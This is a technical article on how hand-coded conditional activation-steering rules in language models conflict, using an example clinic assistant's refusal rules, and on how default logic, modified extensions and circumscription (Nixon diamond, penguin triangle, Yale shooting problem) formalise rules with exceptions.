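# Handling exceptions and conflicts among hand-coded conditional rules inside neural networks

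## Conditional rules on a network's activations and how they collide

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. While it runs, software can read and change the numbers it computes, called activations. Engineers use this access to add if-then rules without retraining the model. Each activation rule pairs a condition on these numbers with an action that changes them. For example, a rule might push the model towards refusing when its activations resemble those of a medical question. Several rules can fire on one input, and some exist only to make exceptions to others, so the system needs a way to decide which rule prevails. Logicians began studying the same problem in the early 1980s for rules written as sentences, such as "birds fly" and "penguins don't fly". They worked out in detail what an exception is and how a set of rules with exceptions can go wrong.

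### From activations to steering vectors

A model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has an activation, or hidden state: a list of numbers, typically a few thousand long. Layers add to this list and do not replace it. As Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik set out in *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), a layer takes the activation h, adds the output of an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and then adds the output of a small feed-forward network:

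m = h + Attention(N(h))

next h = m + FeedForward(N(m))

Here N rescales the numbers before they enter each block. The running total is the residual stream. *VIAS* (Mittal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the representation the model uses to choose the next token, so editing it changes what the model does.

A steering vector is a direction that engineers add to the activations to push behaviour one way. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) gives the usual recipe. Collect a set of prompts, and for each prompt one response that shows the behaviour and one that does not. Run both through the model, record the activations at a chosen layer, subtract the second from the first, and average the differences over all pairs. Whatever the two responses share, such as the topic, largely cancels, and the hope is that the behaviour remains. An early method, Activation Addition, made do with a single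 pair, according to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026); its successor, Contrastive Activation Addition, averages over many. Plain steering then reads

h' = h + αv

where v is the vector and α the strength. A positive α steers towards the behaviour and a negative α away from it.

The steered state h' may differ from the state the model would have reached had it come to refuse by itself. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested whether steering reproduces such natural states on two tasks, putting verbs into the past tense and translating English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change in the activation, and at natural size they had little effect. A steering vector can therefore change the output strongly without storing a conclusion that a later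 rule could read and retract.

### Gates, and what engineers write by hand

Plain steering acts on every input. With a refusal vector, that means an assistant that refuses to name two countries that use the euro. Gated steering adds a switch:

h' = h + g(h)αv

The gate g(h) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the action applies. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method, Conditional Activation Steering, in which the gate takes only the values 0 and 1. The method uses cosine similarity to compare h with a condition vector c, obtained from contrasting prompts much as v comes from contrasting responses. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The method takes the cosine between h and its projection onto c, which equals the absolute value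 of the cosine between h and c. The gate opens if the result exceeds a threshold θ or, at some layers, if it falls below θ. Other methods let the gate vary continuously. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) describes one, DSAS, whose gate is the output of a small classifier, so the push grows with the evidence that the condition holds.

A rule uses separate vectors to detect and to act because a direction that is good for one job can be bad for the other. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found directions in the attention heads of three models that separate texts with a concept from texts without it very well, yet suppress the concept when added. An engineer who finds that a direction detects "medical" or "refusal" therefore can't be certain what adding it will do.

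Only part of such a rule is hand-coded. The engineer chooses the condition and the response, such as refusing medical questions, joins conditions with *and*, *or* and *not*, and sets any order of precedence. Lee and colleagues also searched by hand for the strength of the refusal vector and the layers to add it at, but used an automatic search to choose the threshold. The vectors are derived from data. For a "health consultation" condition, Lee and colleagues contrasted 700 health prompts with 3,500 prompts from five other categories, so the condition detects whatever distinguishes those 700 prompts from the others, which may differ from what a doctor would call a medical question.

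When several rules act at the same layer, their vectors are added together, and as *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) points out, a sum is the same in any order. Listing one rule above another in a configuration file therefore changes nothing by itself. Order matters when one rule acts at an early layer and another rule's gate depends on activations at a later layer, because the first rule has already altered those activations.

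### Five rules for a clinic's assistant

A clinic's website might have an assistant that books appointments and explains opening hours. The clinic wants its staff to give medical advice, with a few exceptions.

| Rule | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The input is a medical question | Refuse |
| R2 | The input is a medical question asking for first aid | Answer |
| R3 | The input is a medical first-aid question about a pet | Refuse |
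| R4 | The writer seems to be a child | Give a short answer |
| R5 | The input is a dosage question | Give a long, detailed answer |

R1 to R3 form a chain of exceptions. A question about the side effects of statins triggers R1 alone. "My father burned his hand on the stove, what do I do?" triggers R1 and R2, and the same question about a dog triggers all three. Most people want the narrower rule to prevail each time, a principle logicians call specificity. In a network, the conditions are nested only if the engineer builds them that way. R2 cannot fire without R1 if its gate requires both R1's own test for "medical" and a test for "first aid". If R2 instead has a single condition vector learned from first-aid prompts, its gate may open on a question that leaves R1's gate closed.

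R1 to R3 determine whether the assistant answers, and R4 and R5 determine how long the answer is. Suppose a ten-year-old asks how much allergy syrup her brother should take after a bee sting. R2 lets the assistant answer, but R4 calls for a short answer and R5 for a long one. Many children ask about other things and many adults ask about doses, so neither R4's condition nor R5's contains the other, and choosing the more specific rule can't resolve the conflict.

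### Conflict and interference

R4 and R5 conflict because they fire together and call for incompatible behaviour. The wording of rules does not always show which ones will fire together. *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that send questions to different models. In its example, a question about quantum tunnelling scored 0.52 for mathematics and 0.89 for science. Both scores cleared the threshold of 0.5, so both rules fired, and the question went to the mathematics model because that rule had the higher priority.

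For conditions of the form "the cosine with this centre exceeds θ", we can work out in advance whether two gates can open together. Each gate opens on a cap of a sphere, and Liu and colleagues note that two caps overlap exactly when the angle between their centres is less than arccos θ₁ + arccos θ₂. With both thresholds at 0.5, that sum is 120 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions lie close to 90 degrees apart, so at that threshold even two unrelated conditions can fire on the same input. Measuring how often real questions land in the overlap requires data.

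Interference is a different problem, in which the vectors for two actions overlap even though their intended effects are compatible. For example, R2 and R4 together require a short answer to a child's first-aid question, which the model can give. But suppose many of the short responses used to make R4's vector were curt refusals. The vector might then have a cosine of 0.5 with the refusal direction. If both vectors have length 1, adding R4's at strength 4 would also push the model 2 units towards refusing, even though nobody wrote a rule to do that.

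Measured overlaps can be much larger. Mittal and colleagues built vectors for workplace values such as integrity and accountability by contrasting responses that followed all the values relevant to a scenario with responses that violated them. The vectors were nearly identical, with cosines of 0.91 to 0.94, because they captured compliance in general. Contrasts that dropped one value at a time reduced the cosines to between 0.09 and 0.45 in absolute value, but still did not give independent control of each value. Length also matters, because longer vectors dominate a plain sum. Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, found that some trait vectors were up to 2.8 times as long as others at the same layer.

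The cosine between two vectors cannot be used to tell conflict from interference. Ghasemi and colleagues measured a cosine of −0.45 between a "concise" and an "expert" vector, a pair close to R4 and R5. Yet an expert can be brief, and whether the two aims exclude each other depends on what the clinic means by "detailed". Separating the vectors deals with the interference, but the ten-year-old's question would still need a decision.

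### Two ways to defeat a rule

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways reasoning can be defeated. In an example from his *Defeasible Reasoning*, someone has concluded that all swans are white, and the ornithologist Herbert then says that not all of them are. Herbert's statement is a rebutting defeater because it is a reason to deny the conclusion. Simon, who is reliable, then says that Herbert is incompetent. This is an undercutting defeater because it removes the reason to rely on Herbert without giving any reason to think that all swans are white. Rebutting is symmetrical, since each of two opposed conclusions rebuts the other, but undercutting is not.

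Rebutting and undercutting both have a counterpart in steering. If R1 adds 4r, where r is the refusal vector, R2 can rebut it by adding −4r. Lee and colleagues removed refusal from chosen categories by reversing the vector's sign. R2 can instead undercut R1 by closing its gate, so that R1 adds nothing. The two designs give the same result on the burned-hand question if both rules act at the same layer, with equal strength and with their gates fully open, because 4r − 4r = 0 leaves the activation unchanged.

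Real rules will rarely meet all those conditions. If the engineer finds first-aid answers too timid and raises R2's strength to 6, the sum becomes −2r, and the assistant is less inclined to refuse than it was with no rules at all. R2 was meant to lift the clinic's refusal, but it now also weakens refusals that the model learned in training, for instance when someone asks for first aid and for something dangerous in the same message. Another problem arises when R1's gate misses a question that R2's gate catches. Rebuttal then leaves −4r, which pushes against a refusal that R1 never added, whereas undercutting leaves nothing. If R2 uses a separately built "answer" vector in place of −r, the cancellation is incomplete from the start. For example, two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of −0.8 add up to a vector of length 0.63, in a direction that the engineer did not choose.

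The conflict is worse when the rules act at different layers. Once R1 has added 4r, every later block takes the shifted activations as input and adds its own response to the residual stream. Subtracting 4r at a later layer removes the original shift but leaves those responses in place. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) measured what happens to such a shift and found it nearly perpendicular to the steering vectors of later layers. Those vectors were trained on reasoning tasks, so refusal may behave somewhat differently, but the equations of the residual stream give no reason to expect a clean cancellation.

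Closing a gate has limits too. With graded gates, the natural form is g₁(1 − g₂), which never drops below zero and so never pushes the wrong way. But it can still leave much of the refusal in place. With g₁ = 0.9 and g₂ = 0.6, undercutting leaves 1.44r, while rebuttal leaves 1.2r. Undercutting also only removes a rule's push. If the model is overcautious and refuses first-aid questions even without R1, closing R1's gate will not produce an answer, so R2 also needs its own push toward answering.

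In Pollock's account, an argument that defeats a defeater reinstates what the defeater had attacked. With gates, R3 can likewise stop R2 from blocking R1, which gives R1 the effective gate g₁(1 − g₂(1 − g₃)). For the burned dog, all three gates are at 1, so this equals 1 and R1's refusal returns without R3 adding a vector. If R3 also adds its own 4r, the total is 8r, and Lee and colleagues warn that strong scaling can disrupt the model's coherence. The engineer therefore has to decide whether R3 should restore R1's refusal or add its own.

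R4 and R5 rebut each other, but neither undercuts the other. Pollock advises withholding belief when two equally reliable witnesses disagree about whether it is raining. The assistant can similarly close both gates and answer at the length it would have chosen without either rule, though a clinic may well prefer that one rule take priority.

### Conclusions that new information can overturn

Ordinary deductive logic is monotonic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains as meaning that if some premises entail a conclusion, they still entail it when more premises are added. In nonmonotonic reasoning, reasoners may retract a conclusion when they learn more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) calls such an inference "defeasible". For example, a reasoner might conclude from "this is a medical question" that the assistant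 should refuse, withdraw that conclusion on learning "it asks for first aid", and restore it on learning "the patient is a dog". A plain sum of vectors has no step that retracts a conclusion. R1's contribution stays in the total, and other rules can only outweigh it, unless some gate depends on another rule.

Four kinds of evidence bear on how such rules should be combined. Default logic, circumscription and defeasible inheritance provide definitions and theorems that determine what follows from a set of rules and identify sets that have several answers or none, but these apply to a steered network only as far as it meets the definitions. Other proofs show that a network with suitable weights can reason with exceptions, but not whether a trained language model does so. The papers and code of existing rule systems document what happens when two rules fire, which may be a deliberate choice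 or an accident of the implementation. Experiments with several steering vectors measure behaviour directly, but Mittal and colleagues and Ghasemi and colleagues both worked with models of roughly three to eight billion parameters and counted it a success when every value or trait appeared at once. That test is informative about interference but much less so about R1 and R2, where success means that one of the rules has no effect.

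## Default logic: rules that apply unless contradicted

Default logic treats a rule with exceptions as permission to draw a conclusion as long as nothing contradicts it. Reiter (1979) proposed it in *A Logic for Default Reasoning* for situations where only some of the facts are known. The logic defines which sets of conclusions the rules permit for a given input. There may be several such sets, or none.

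### The parts of a default

A default has a prerequisite, one or more justifications and a conclusion. The usual notation is

prerequisite : justifications / conclusion

and it means that if we believe the prerequisite, and nothing we believe contradicts any justification, we may draw the conclusion. Antoniou, in *A Tutorial on Default Logics*, gives a rule that German football organisers might use:

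football : ¬snow / game takes place

The sign ¬ means "not". With a default rule, the organisers can assume there will be no snow until they learn otherwise. Under the ordinary rule "if there is a football match and no snow, the game takes place", they would first have to establish that it won't snow, so they could not schedule a match in winter.

A default theory combines a set of defaults with a set of facts that have no exceptions, such as "all penguins are birds". Reiter had beliefs about the world in mind, but the notation also suits instructions such as the clinic's rules. *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025) uses the same form for obligations and permissions. In this form, R1 becomes "medical : refuse / refuse".

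### Building an extension

The difficulty is deciding what the justifications must be consistent with. If we check them only against the facts, two rules with opposite conclusions can both apply. If we check them against the conclusions drawn so far, a later conclusion may still contradict what an earlier rule assumed.

Antoniou's procedure uses two lists. The first, In, holds the facts, the conclusions drawn so far and everything that follows logically from them. The second, Out, holds the negation of every justification used so far. We apply defaults one at a time, each at most once, and only if In contains the default's prerequisite and doesn't contradict any of its justifications. If a sentence ever ends up on both lists, the run fails. If the run has not failed and no further default applies, In is an extension.

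Antoniou's example concerns a Sunday in the holidays. It has two defaults, in which ∧ means "and":

D1: Sunday : go fishing ∧ ¬wake late / go fishing

D2: holidays : wake late / wake late

| First step | In, besides the facts | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Apply D1 | go fishing | D2 still applies and adds "wake late", which contradicts what D1 assumed, so the run fails |
| Apply D2 | wake late | D1 can't apply, because In contradicts its justification, so In is an extension |

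The theory therefore has one extension, in which we wake late and draw no conclusion about fishing.

Reiter's own definition has no order of steps. Take any candidate set of beliefs E and compute Γ(E), the smallest set that meets three requirements:

1. It contains the facts.
2. It contains everything that follows logically from its members.
3. It contains the conclusion of every default whose prerequisite is in Γ(E) and whose justifications E does not contradict.

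E is an extension exactly when it is a fixed point of Γ, meaning that Γ(E) = E. Suppose E consists of the two facts, "go fishing", and everything that follows from them. Nothing in E contradicts waking late, so Γ(E) contains "wake late". E does not contain it, so E is not an extension.

The word "smallest" excludes beliefs that no rule supports. Antoniou considers the default that Australians typically drink beer, and a candidate extension E, "she is Australian and does not drink beer". E contradicts the default's justification, so the default cannot apply, and the set need not include the belief that she drinks beer. Γ(E) therefore contains only "she is Australian" and its consequences. E is not an extension because it also contains the belief that she doesn't drink beer, which nothing has produced.

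### Normal and semi-normal defaults

A default is normal if its only justification is its conclusion, as in "bird : flies / flies". It is semi-normal if its justification is the conclusion plus a further condition, as in "bird : flies ∧ ¬penguin / flies". In the holiday Sunday example, D2 is normal and D1 is semi-normal. Reiter at first claimed that all naturally occurring defaults are normal, but Reiter and Criscuolo (1980) withdrew the claim in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning* after finding that it seems true only if one ignores how defaults interact.

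Reiter had good reason to prefer normal defaults, because a theory whose defaults are all normal always has an extension. A normal default assumes only the conclusion it adds to In. Any later default that contradicts this conclusion also contradicts In and cannot apply, so no run fails.

Normal theories are also semi-monotonic. If we add more normal defaults and leave the facts alone, every old extension is contained in some new one. New facts can still overturn conclusions, but new normal defaults can't eliminate an old set of beliefs. This stability can help people who maintain a growing set of rules, but it is an obstacle when a new rule is meant to be an exception to an old one.

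### The Nixon diamond

Typically, Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not. Reiter and Criscuolo asked what to assume about John, who is both. The example later became known as the Nixon diamond, after the Quaker and Republican president Richard Nixon. Its two defaults are normal:

Quaker : pacifist / pacifist

Republican : ¬pacifist / ¬pacifist

Whichever default we apply first blocks the other. For example, applying the first adds "pacifist" to In, so the second can't apply. The theory therefore has two extensions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he isn't.

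A sceptical reasoner accepts only what both extensions contain, so takes no view on Nixon's pacifism. A credulous reasoner chooses one extension and accepts all of it. Reiter and Criscuolo thought that we should assume nothing about John. But they would assume that an adult full-time student is not employed, although the rules again conflict: full-time students typically are not employed, and adults typically are. Both pairs of rules have the same form, so the preference must come from what we know about students and work.

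When a ten-year-old asks about a dose, R4 and R5 form a Nixon diamond, with one extension that contains a short answer and another that contains a long one. Piazza and Sabatini argue that reasoning about norms has to be credulous, because a sceptic would discard obligations that an agent could fulfil. Their point is fair here, since each of the clinic's two rules asks for a particular length and a sceptic would apply neither. But credulous reasoning permits either length without indicating which to choose. The engineer needs something extra to decide, such as the explicit priorities that later versions of default logic add.

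Scepticism also differs from switching both rules off. Suppose the clinic adds two more defaults: short answers end with its phone number, and long answers do too. Both extensions then contain the phone number, so a sceptical reasoner concludes that the answer includes it, while leaving the length open. If R4 and R5 were switched off instead, the reasoner would conclude neither "short" nor "long", so neither new default would apply.

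### The penguin triangle

Now suppose that Tweety is a penguin, that all penguins are birds, and that we have two normal defaults:

bird : flies / flies

penguin : ¬flies / ¬flies

Most people would say that Tweety doesn't fly, but default logic yields two extensions, as it does for Nixon, and Tweety flies in one of them. The facts include "all penguins are birds", which shows that the second rule is more specific. But the definition of an extension uses the facts only to derive prerequisites and check consistency, not to compare prerequisites with each other. Poole (1985), in *On the Comparison of Theories*, identified such cases, where two answers are possible but one is preferable, as a problem for systems that reason with defaults.

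The second extension disappears if "no penguin flies" is a fact, because the bird default then contradicts the facts. Conflicting extensions arise when the exception itself has exceptions, as R2 does. If R1 and R2 are normal defaults, and it is a fact that the assistant cannot both refuse and answer, the question about the burned hand has one extension in which the assistant refuses and another in which it answers.

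Before the clinic wrote R2, the burned-hand question had an extension that contained the refusal. By semi-monotonicity, some extension will still contain it however many normal defaults the clinic adds. To remove the refusal from every extension, the clinic has to change R1, add facts, or use something other than normal defaults.

### Writing exceptions into the general rule

Reiter and Criscuolo's repair is to make the general rule semi-normal:

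bird : flies ∧ ¬penguin / flies

For Tweety, the fact "penguin" contradicts the justification, so only the penguin rule applies and one extension remains. If we know only that an animal is a bird, the rule works as before. The condition "not a penguin" has to be a justification because, if it were a prerequisite, we would have to establish it before concluding that any bird flies.

The clinic's chain of exceptions becomes

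R1: medical : refuse ∧ ¬first aid / refuse

R2: medical ∧ first aid : answer ∧ ¬pet / answer

R3: medical ∧ first aid ∧ pet : refuse / refuse

Each question now has exactly one extension. For the burned dog, "first aid" blocks R1, "pet" blocks R2, and R3 produces the refusal. Blocking R2 does not reactivate R1, so R3 needs its own conclusion.

The same device can express Pollock's undercutting. In Reiter and Criscuolo's example, high-school dropouts are typically adults, and adults are typically employed. Written as normal defaults, these rules chain to the conclusion that a dropout is employed, where most of us would rather draw no conclusion. Changing the second default to "adult : employed ∧ ¬dropout / employed" blocks this conclusion without implying that dropouts are unemployed.

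The repair makes the rules harder to change. Suppose the clinic decides that its nurses should get answers to medical questions. The new rule is easy to write, but R1 now needs "∧ ¬nurse" in its justification. So does R3, if a nurse who asks about a burned dog should get an answer. Reiter and Criscuolo concluded that default theories are not extensible as ordinary logical theories are, because a rule that is correct in isolation can produce unwarranted conclusions when added to others. They proposed a maintenance program that would examine each pair of defaults with contradictory conclusions and try to prove that no case satisfies both prerequisites. If it failed, the designer would decide what should happen in such a case, and the program would rewrite the rules accordingly. With 20 rules for refusing and 20 for answering, the program could have to examine 400 pairs.

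A complete list of exceptions may not exist. Sacco, Bozzato and Kutz (2024) argue in *Know your exceptions* that for most everyday generalisations, nobody can be sure of having found them all. A rule that claims to list every exception will probably be false, while a rule that holds "unless something interferes" has hardly any content. They also distinguish exceptions, where both the general rule and the unusual case are correct, from counterexamples, which show that the rule is false, and errors, where someone has recorded the case wrongly. A clinic that finds a wrongly refused question should make the same distinction before it edits R1, because a badly set gate needs a new threshold, not another exception.

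In some cases we can replace semi-normal defaults with normal ones and keep the guarantee that an extension exists. If birds are typically not penguins, we can write the normal default "bird : ¬penguin / ¬penguin" and add a second one concluding that birds that are not penguins fly. Reiter and Criscuolo point out that the extra default is not always natural. Adults are typically married and 21-year-olds are an exception, but hardly anyone would include "adults are typically not 21" in a description of the world.

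An engineer can also plan for exceptions in advance. If R1's justification contains "¬R1 blocked" from the start, the engineer can pair the nurse rule with a second default that concludes "R1 blocked", without editing R1. Someone still has to decide which rules each exception blocks.

### Exceptions in a circle

Semi-normal defaults come without the guarantee that an extension exists. Imagine that three members of the clinic's staff each add a rule to keep messages short:

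- Include a warning, unless the message gives a phone number.
- Give a phone number, unless the message contains a link.
- Include a link, unless the message contains a warning.

Write w, p and l for the warning, the phone number and the link. The defaults, which have no prerequisite, are

: w ∧ ¬p / w

: p ∧ ¬l / p

: l ∧ ¬w / l

Suppose an extension contains the warning. Then the third rule can't apply, so there is no link, and the second rule adds the phone number. But the phone number blocks the first rule, which is the only rule that can add the warning. Suppose instead that the extension doesn't contain the warning. Then the third rule adds the link, and the link blocks the second rule. Without a phone number, the first rule adds the warning. Both cases are contradictory, so the theory has no extension.

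The trouble comes from the odd number of rules. Items alternate between present and absent around the circle, so with three rules the first item would have to be both. Two rules that block each other, as in the Nixon diamond, give two extensions, and so does a circle of four.

The problem also affects unrelated rules. Antoniou shows that the default ": p / p" alone has one extension, which contains p. Adding ": q / ¬q", a default whose conclusion contradicts its own assumption, leaves the whole theory without an extension, even though q is unrelated to p. So if the clinic adds the three message rules to R1, R2 and R3, it also loses the extension for the burned hand. When there are no extensions, every sentence trivially belongs to all of them, so a sceptic would by definition have to accept both that the assistant should refuse and that it shouldn't.

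Antoniou describes two attitudes to default theories that have no extension. One is that such a theory contains a mistake, and the logic is no more at fault than a programming language is for a bug in a program. The other is that a useful logic should tolerate some bad rules when the rules come from many sources.

### Modified extensions

The logician Witold Łukaszewicz took the second view and changed the definition in 1988. In his version, a default may apply only if its conclusion doesn't contradict the assumptions of any default already applied. A run therefore stops just before the step that would make it fail, and the result counts as a modified extension. Formally, this is a pair of sets, one for the conclusions and one for the justifications that support them.

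Every default theory has at least one modified extension. Piazza and Sabatini find three modified extensions for a circle of three defaults with the same form as the message rules, each containing one of the three conclusions. Under each one, the clinic's message would contain only a warning, only a phone number or only a link. Modified extensions are semi-monotonic for every kind of default, so adding a rule never invalidates an old set of conclusions.

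In exchange, Łukaszewicz gave up the requirement that a rule apply whenever nothing contradicts it. The message with only a warning has no link, so the second rule should have added a phone number. It doesn't, because the first rule has already been applied and later rules can't contradict its assumption.

This protection also weakens exceptions. On the holiday Sunday, Reiter's definition gives a single extension, in which waking late defeats the plan to fish. Łukaszewicz's definition adds a second, in which we go fishing and the rule about waking late never applies. Whether this affects the clinic depends on how it establishes that a question is about first aid. If "first aid" is a fact about the input, it blocks the semi-normal R1 from the start under either definition. But if "first aid" is itself the conclusion of a default, say from the word "burned", there is a modified extension in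 which R1 applies first and blocks that conclusion. Semi-monotonicity can therefore be a drawback, since people usually add an exception to remove an old conclusion, and Antoniou notes that some researchers don't want it at all.

Delgrande and Schaub showed how to translate theories from the major variants into Reiter's original logic, so that an extension of the translated theory yields an extension of the variant theory. Choosing a variant therefore does not require separate software.

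### How hard it is to find the answer

Georg Gottlob determined in 1992 how hard default reasoning is when the rules use only propositional logic, which has "and", "or" and "not" but no "all" or "some". *The Complexity of Reasoning for Fragments of Default Logic* (Beyersdorff, Meier and colleagues, 2008) summarises the result. Deciding whether an extension exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and so is deciding whether some extension contains a given conclusion. Deciding whether every extension contains it is Π₂ᵖ-complete.

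These classes lie one level above NP, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. In default logic, checking a solution is also hard. We can guess which defaults apply, but to confirm the guess we must show that their justifications are consistent with everything else, and testing consistency is NP-complete. Π₂ᵖ contains the problems in Σ₂ᵖ with the "yes" and "no" answers exchanged.

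Stillman (1992), in *The Complexity of Propositional Default Logics*, proved that both questions about a given conclusion remain just as hard when all the defaults are normal, which is a simpler kind of rule. Such a theory always has an extension, but finding out what its extensions contain can still take a very long time.

All of this concerns the worst case as rule sets grow. The clinic's five rules have 32 subsets, and a laptop can test them all almost instantly. Forty rules have about a trillion subsets, although each consistency check is easy when the rules are as simple as the clinic's. A network that does a fixed amount of computation per token can't solve the general problem, unless complexity theorists are badly wrong about these classes. It might still correctly answer every question the clinic receives.

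### From theorems to networks

The definitions behind these theorems require that each sentence is either in the set or not, that the consistency check never errs, and that every conclusion stays available to the other rules. Activations meet these conditions at best roughly, since a gate can be partly open and a steering vector need not store a conclusion. The theorem that normal defaults always have an extension therefore doesn't guarantee that a network with R1 and R2 will reach one. It might add both vectors and produce a compromise answer that belongs to neither extension.

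Counterexamples from default logic carry over to neural networks more easily. No message can contain a warning, a phone number and a link each exactly when its rule calls for it, whatever kind of machine writes the message. A language model given those three rules will still write something, because its computation always ends in some output. An engineer can therefore know before testing that the output will violate at least one rule, but has to run a test to find out which.

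If the rules have two extensions, one that permits refusing the burned-hand question and one that permits answering it, but the model refuses every time, then something other than the rules is causing the refusals. It may be the length of a vector, the order of the layers, or a tendency learned in training. Default logic can't identify which of these it is, but it can show the engineer where the model's behavior depends on something that nobody wrote down.

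## Circumscription: assuming as few exceptions as possible

Default logic adds a new kind of rule to ordinary logic, whereas circumscription keeps the rules as ordinary if-then sentences and disregards every situation with more exceptions than the facts require. The computer scientist John McCarthy, in *Circumscription* (1980), illustrated the need for it with a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowboat that holds two. Nothing in the puzzle rules out a bridge half a mile upstream or a leak in the boat, and nobody could list every such possibility in order to exclude it. McCarthy proposed assuming that the only things that can stop the boat are those whose existence follows from the facts.

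### Keeping only the most normal models

McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, applied the idea to rules with exceptions by adding a predicate ab, for "abnormal". "Birds fly" becomes

bird(x) ∧ ¬ab(x) → flies(x)

or "any bird that is not abnormal flies". This sentence alone commits us to very little, since we could make it true by calling every bird abnormal. Circumscription closes that loophole by making as few things abnormal as the facts allow.

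Take three facts:

1. Any bird that is not abnormal flies.
2. Tweety and Joe are birds.
3. Joe does not fly.

A model is a complete description of a situation in which all the facts are true. Joe is abnormal in every model, because otherwise fact 1 would make him fly. That leaves three possibilities for Tweety:

| Model | Abnormal | Does Tweety fly? |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | Joe | Yes |
| M2 | Joe, Tweety | Yes |
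| M3 | Joe, Tweety | No |

The abnormal set in M1 is a proper subset of the abnormal sets in M2 and M3, so M1 is the only minimal model. A conclusion follows by circumscription if it is true in every minimal model, so we conclude that Tweety flies. If we later learn that Tweety doesn't fly, only M3 remains, so we withdraw the conclusion.

In symbols, let A(ab, flies) stand for all the facts together. Circumscribing ab gives

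A(ab, flies) ∧ ∀ab′ ∀flies′ [(A(ab′, flies′) ∧ ∀x(ab′(x) → ab(x))) → ∀x(ab(x) ↔ ab′(x))]

where ∀ means "for every" and ↔ means "exactly when". The first part states the facts. The second considers any other choice of abnormal things and flying things that also fits the facts. If that choice makes nothing abnormal that wasn't abnormal before, it must make exactly the same things abnormal. In other words, nobody can shrink the abnormal set without breaking a fact. With finitely many objects, consistent facts always have a minimal model, so we never face the lack of an answer that some default theories produce.

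The formula lets "abnormal" and "flies" vary but holds "bird" fixed. McCarthy points out that if every predicate in the bird axioms could vary, and the facts named no particular bird, the abnormal set would be smallest in a world with no birds. Similarly, in the clinic, if "first aid" can vary, a reasoner will assume that an unclear question is not about first aid, merely because that avoids an exception to R1. The clinic should therefore settle what the question is about before it minimises exceptions.

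With only one kind of abnormality, a bird that can't fly would also count as an exception to the rule that birds have feathers, though it usually has them. McCarthy therefore made things abnormal only in some "aspect". *Making the right exceptions* (Bastiaanse and Veltman, 2016) uses one abnormality predicate per rule. In its example, adults normally have a driver's licence, and adults normally have a bank account. John is an adult without a licence, so he is an exception to the first rule, but we can still conclude that he has a bank account.

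### Penguins and priorities

Let Tweety now be a penguin, and let all penguins be birds:

bird(x) ∧ ¬ab₁(x) → flies(x)

penguin(x) ∧ ¬ab₂(x) → ¬flies(x)

Tweety is an exception to the penguin rule if he flies and to the bird rule if he doesn't. Neither set of exceptions contains the other, so both models are minimal and we can't conclude whether he flies. McCarthy obtained the same result for Nixon and was content to have avoided a contradiction, but in the penguin case we should clearly conclude that Tweety doesn't fly.

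His first remedy was to add penguin(x) → ab₁(x), which he called a "cancellation of inheritance" axiom. It blocks the bird rule for penguins without stating that they can't fly. Tweety is now abnormal as a bird in every model, so a model in which he flies has an unnecessary second exception.

Knoks (2012), in *Abnormality Counts!*, objects that someone has to write down every exception to every rule in this way. One of McCarthy's own examples shows how easily a gap appears. Things normally don't fly, birds are exempt from that rule, canaries normally fly, and Tweety is a canary. The axioms don't include "canaries are birds", so the exemption doesn't apply to Tweety and they don't settle whether he flies.

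Prioritised circumscription instead minimises some kinds of abnormality before others. For the penguin, we first keep the models with the smallest ab₂, and among those we keep the ones with the smallest ab₁. The first step eliminates the model in which Tweety flies, because it contains an exception to the penguin rule that the other model lacks. Only the model in which Tweety doesn't fly remains, so the second step eliminates nothing.

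The clinic would minimise exceptions to R3 first, then to R2, then to R1. For the burned dog, answering breaks R1 and R3, while refusing breaks only R2. Plain minimisation doesn't favour either option, even though refusing breaks fewer rules, because {R2} is not a subset of {R1, R3}. With priorities, refusing is preferred because it doesn't break R3. But the clinic has to supply the order. McCarthy hoped to derive it from sentences in the database and reported that he hadn't yet worked out how.

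### The Yale shooting problem

Most events leave most facts unchanged. If John wakes up and then eats breakfast, he is presumably still awake, but ordinary logic needs a separate axiom for each such combination of fact and event. This is called the frame problem. McCarthy proposed replacing those axioms with one: a fact that holds before an event still holds afterwards, unless it is abnormal with respect to that event in that situation. Minimising abnormality should then keep every fact the same unless there is a reason for it to change.

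Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested the proposal on a story that became known as the Yale shooting problem, after their university. It has four axioms:

1. A person is alive at the start.
2. Loading the gun makes it loaded.
3. Shooting the person with a loaded gun kills them, and is abnormal with respect to their staying alive.
4. Facts persist through events unless they are abnormal in the sense above.

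Someone loads the gun, waits for a while and then shoots. The axioms have two minimal models:

| Situation | Intended model | Unintended model |
|---|---|---|
| S0, start | Alive | Alive |
| S1, after loading | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded |
| S2, after waiting | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun unloaded |
| S3, after shooting | Dead | Alive |
| Abnormality in the story | Shooting ends the person's life | Waiting unloads the gun |

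No axiom gives a reason for the gun to become unloaded. But each sequence of events contains one abnormality, and neither abnormality includes the other, so circumscription implies only that the person is either alive or dead in S3.

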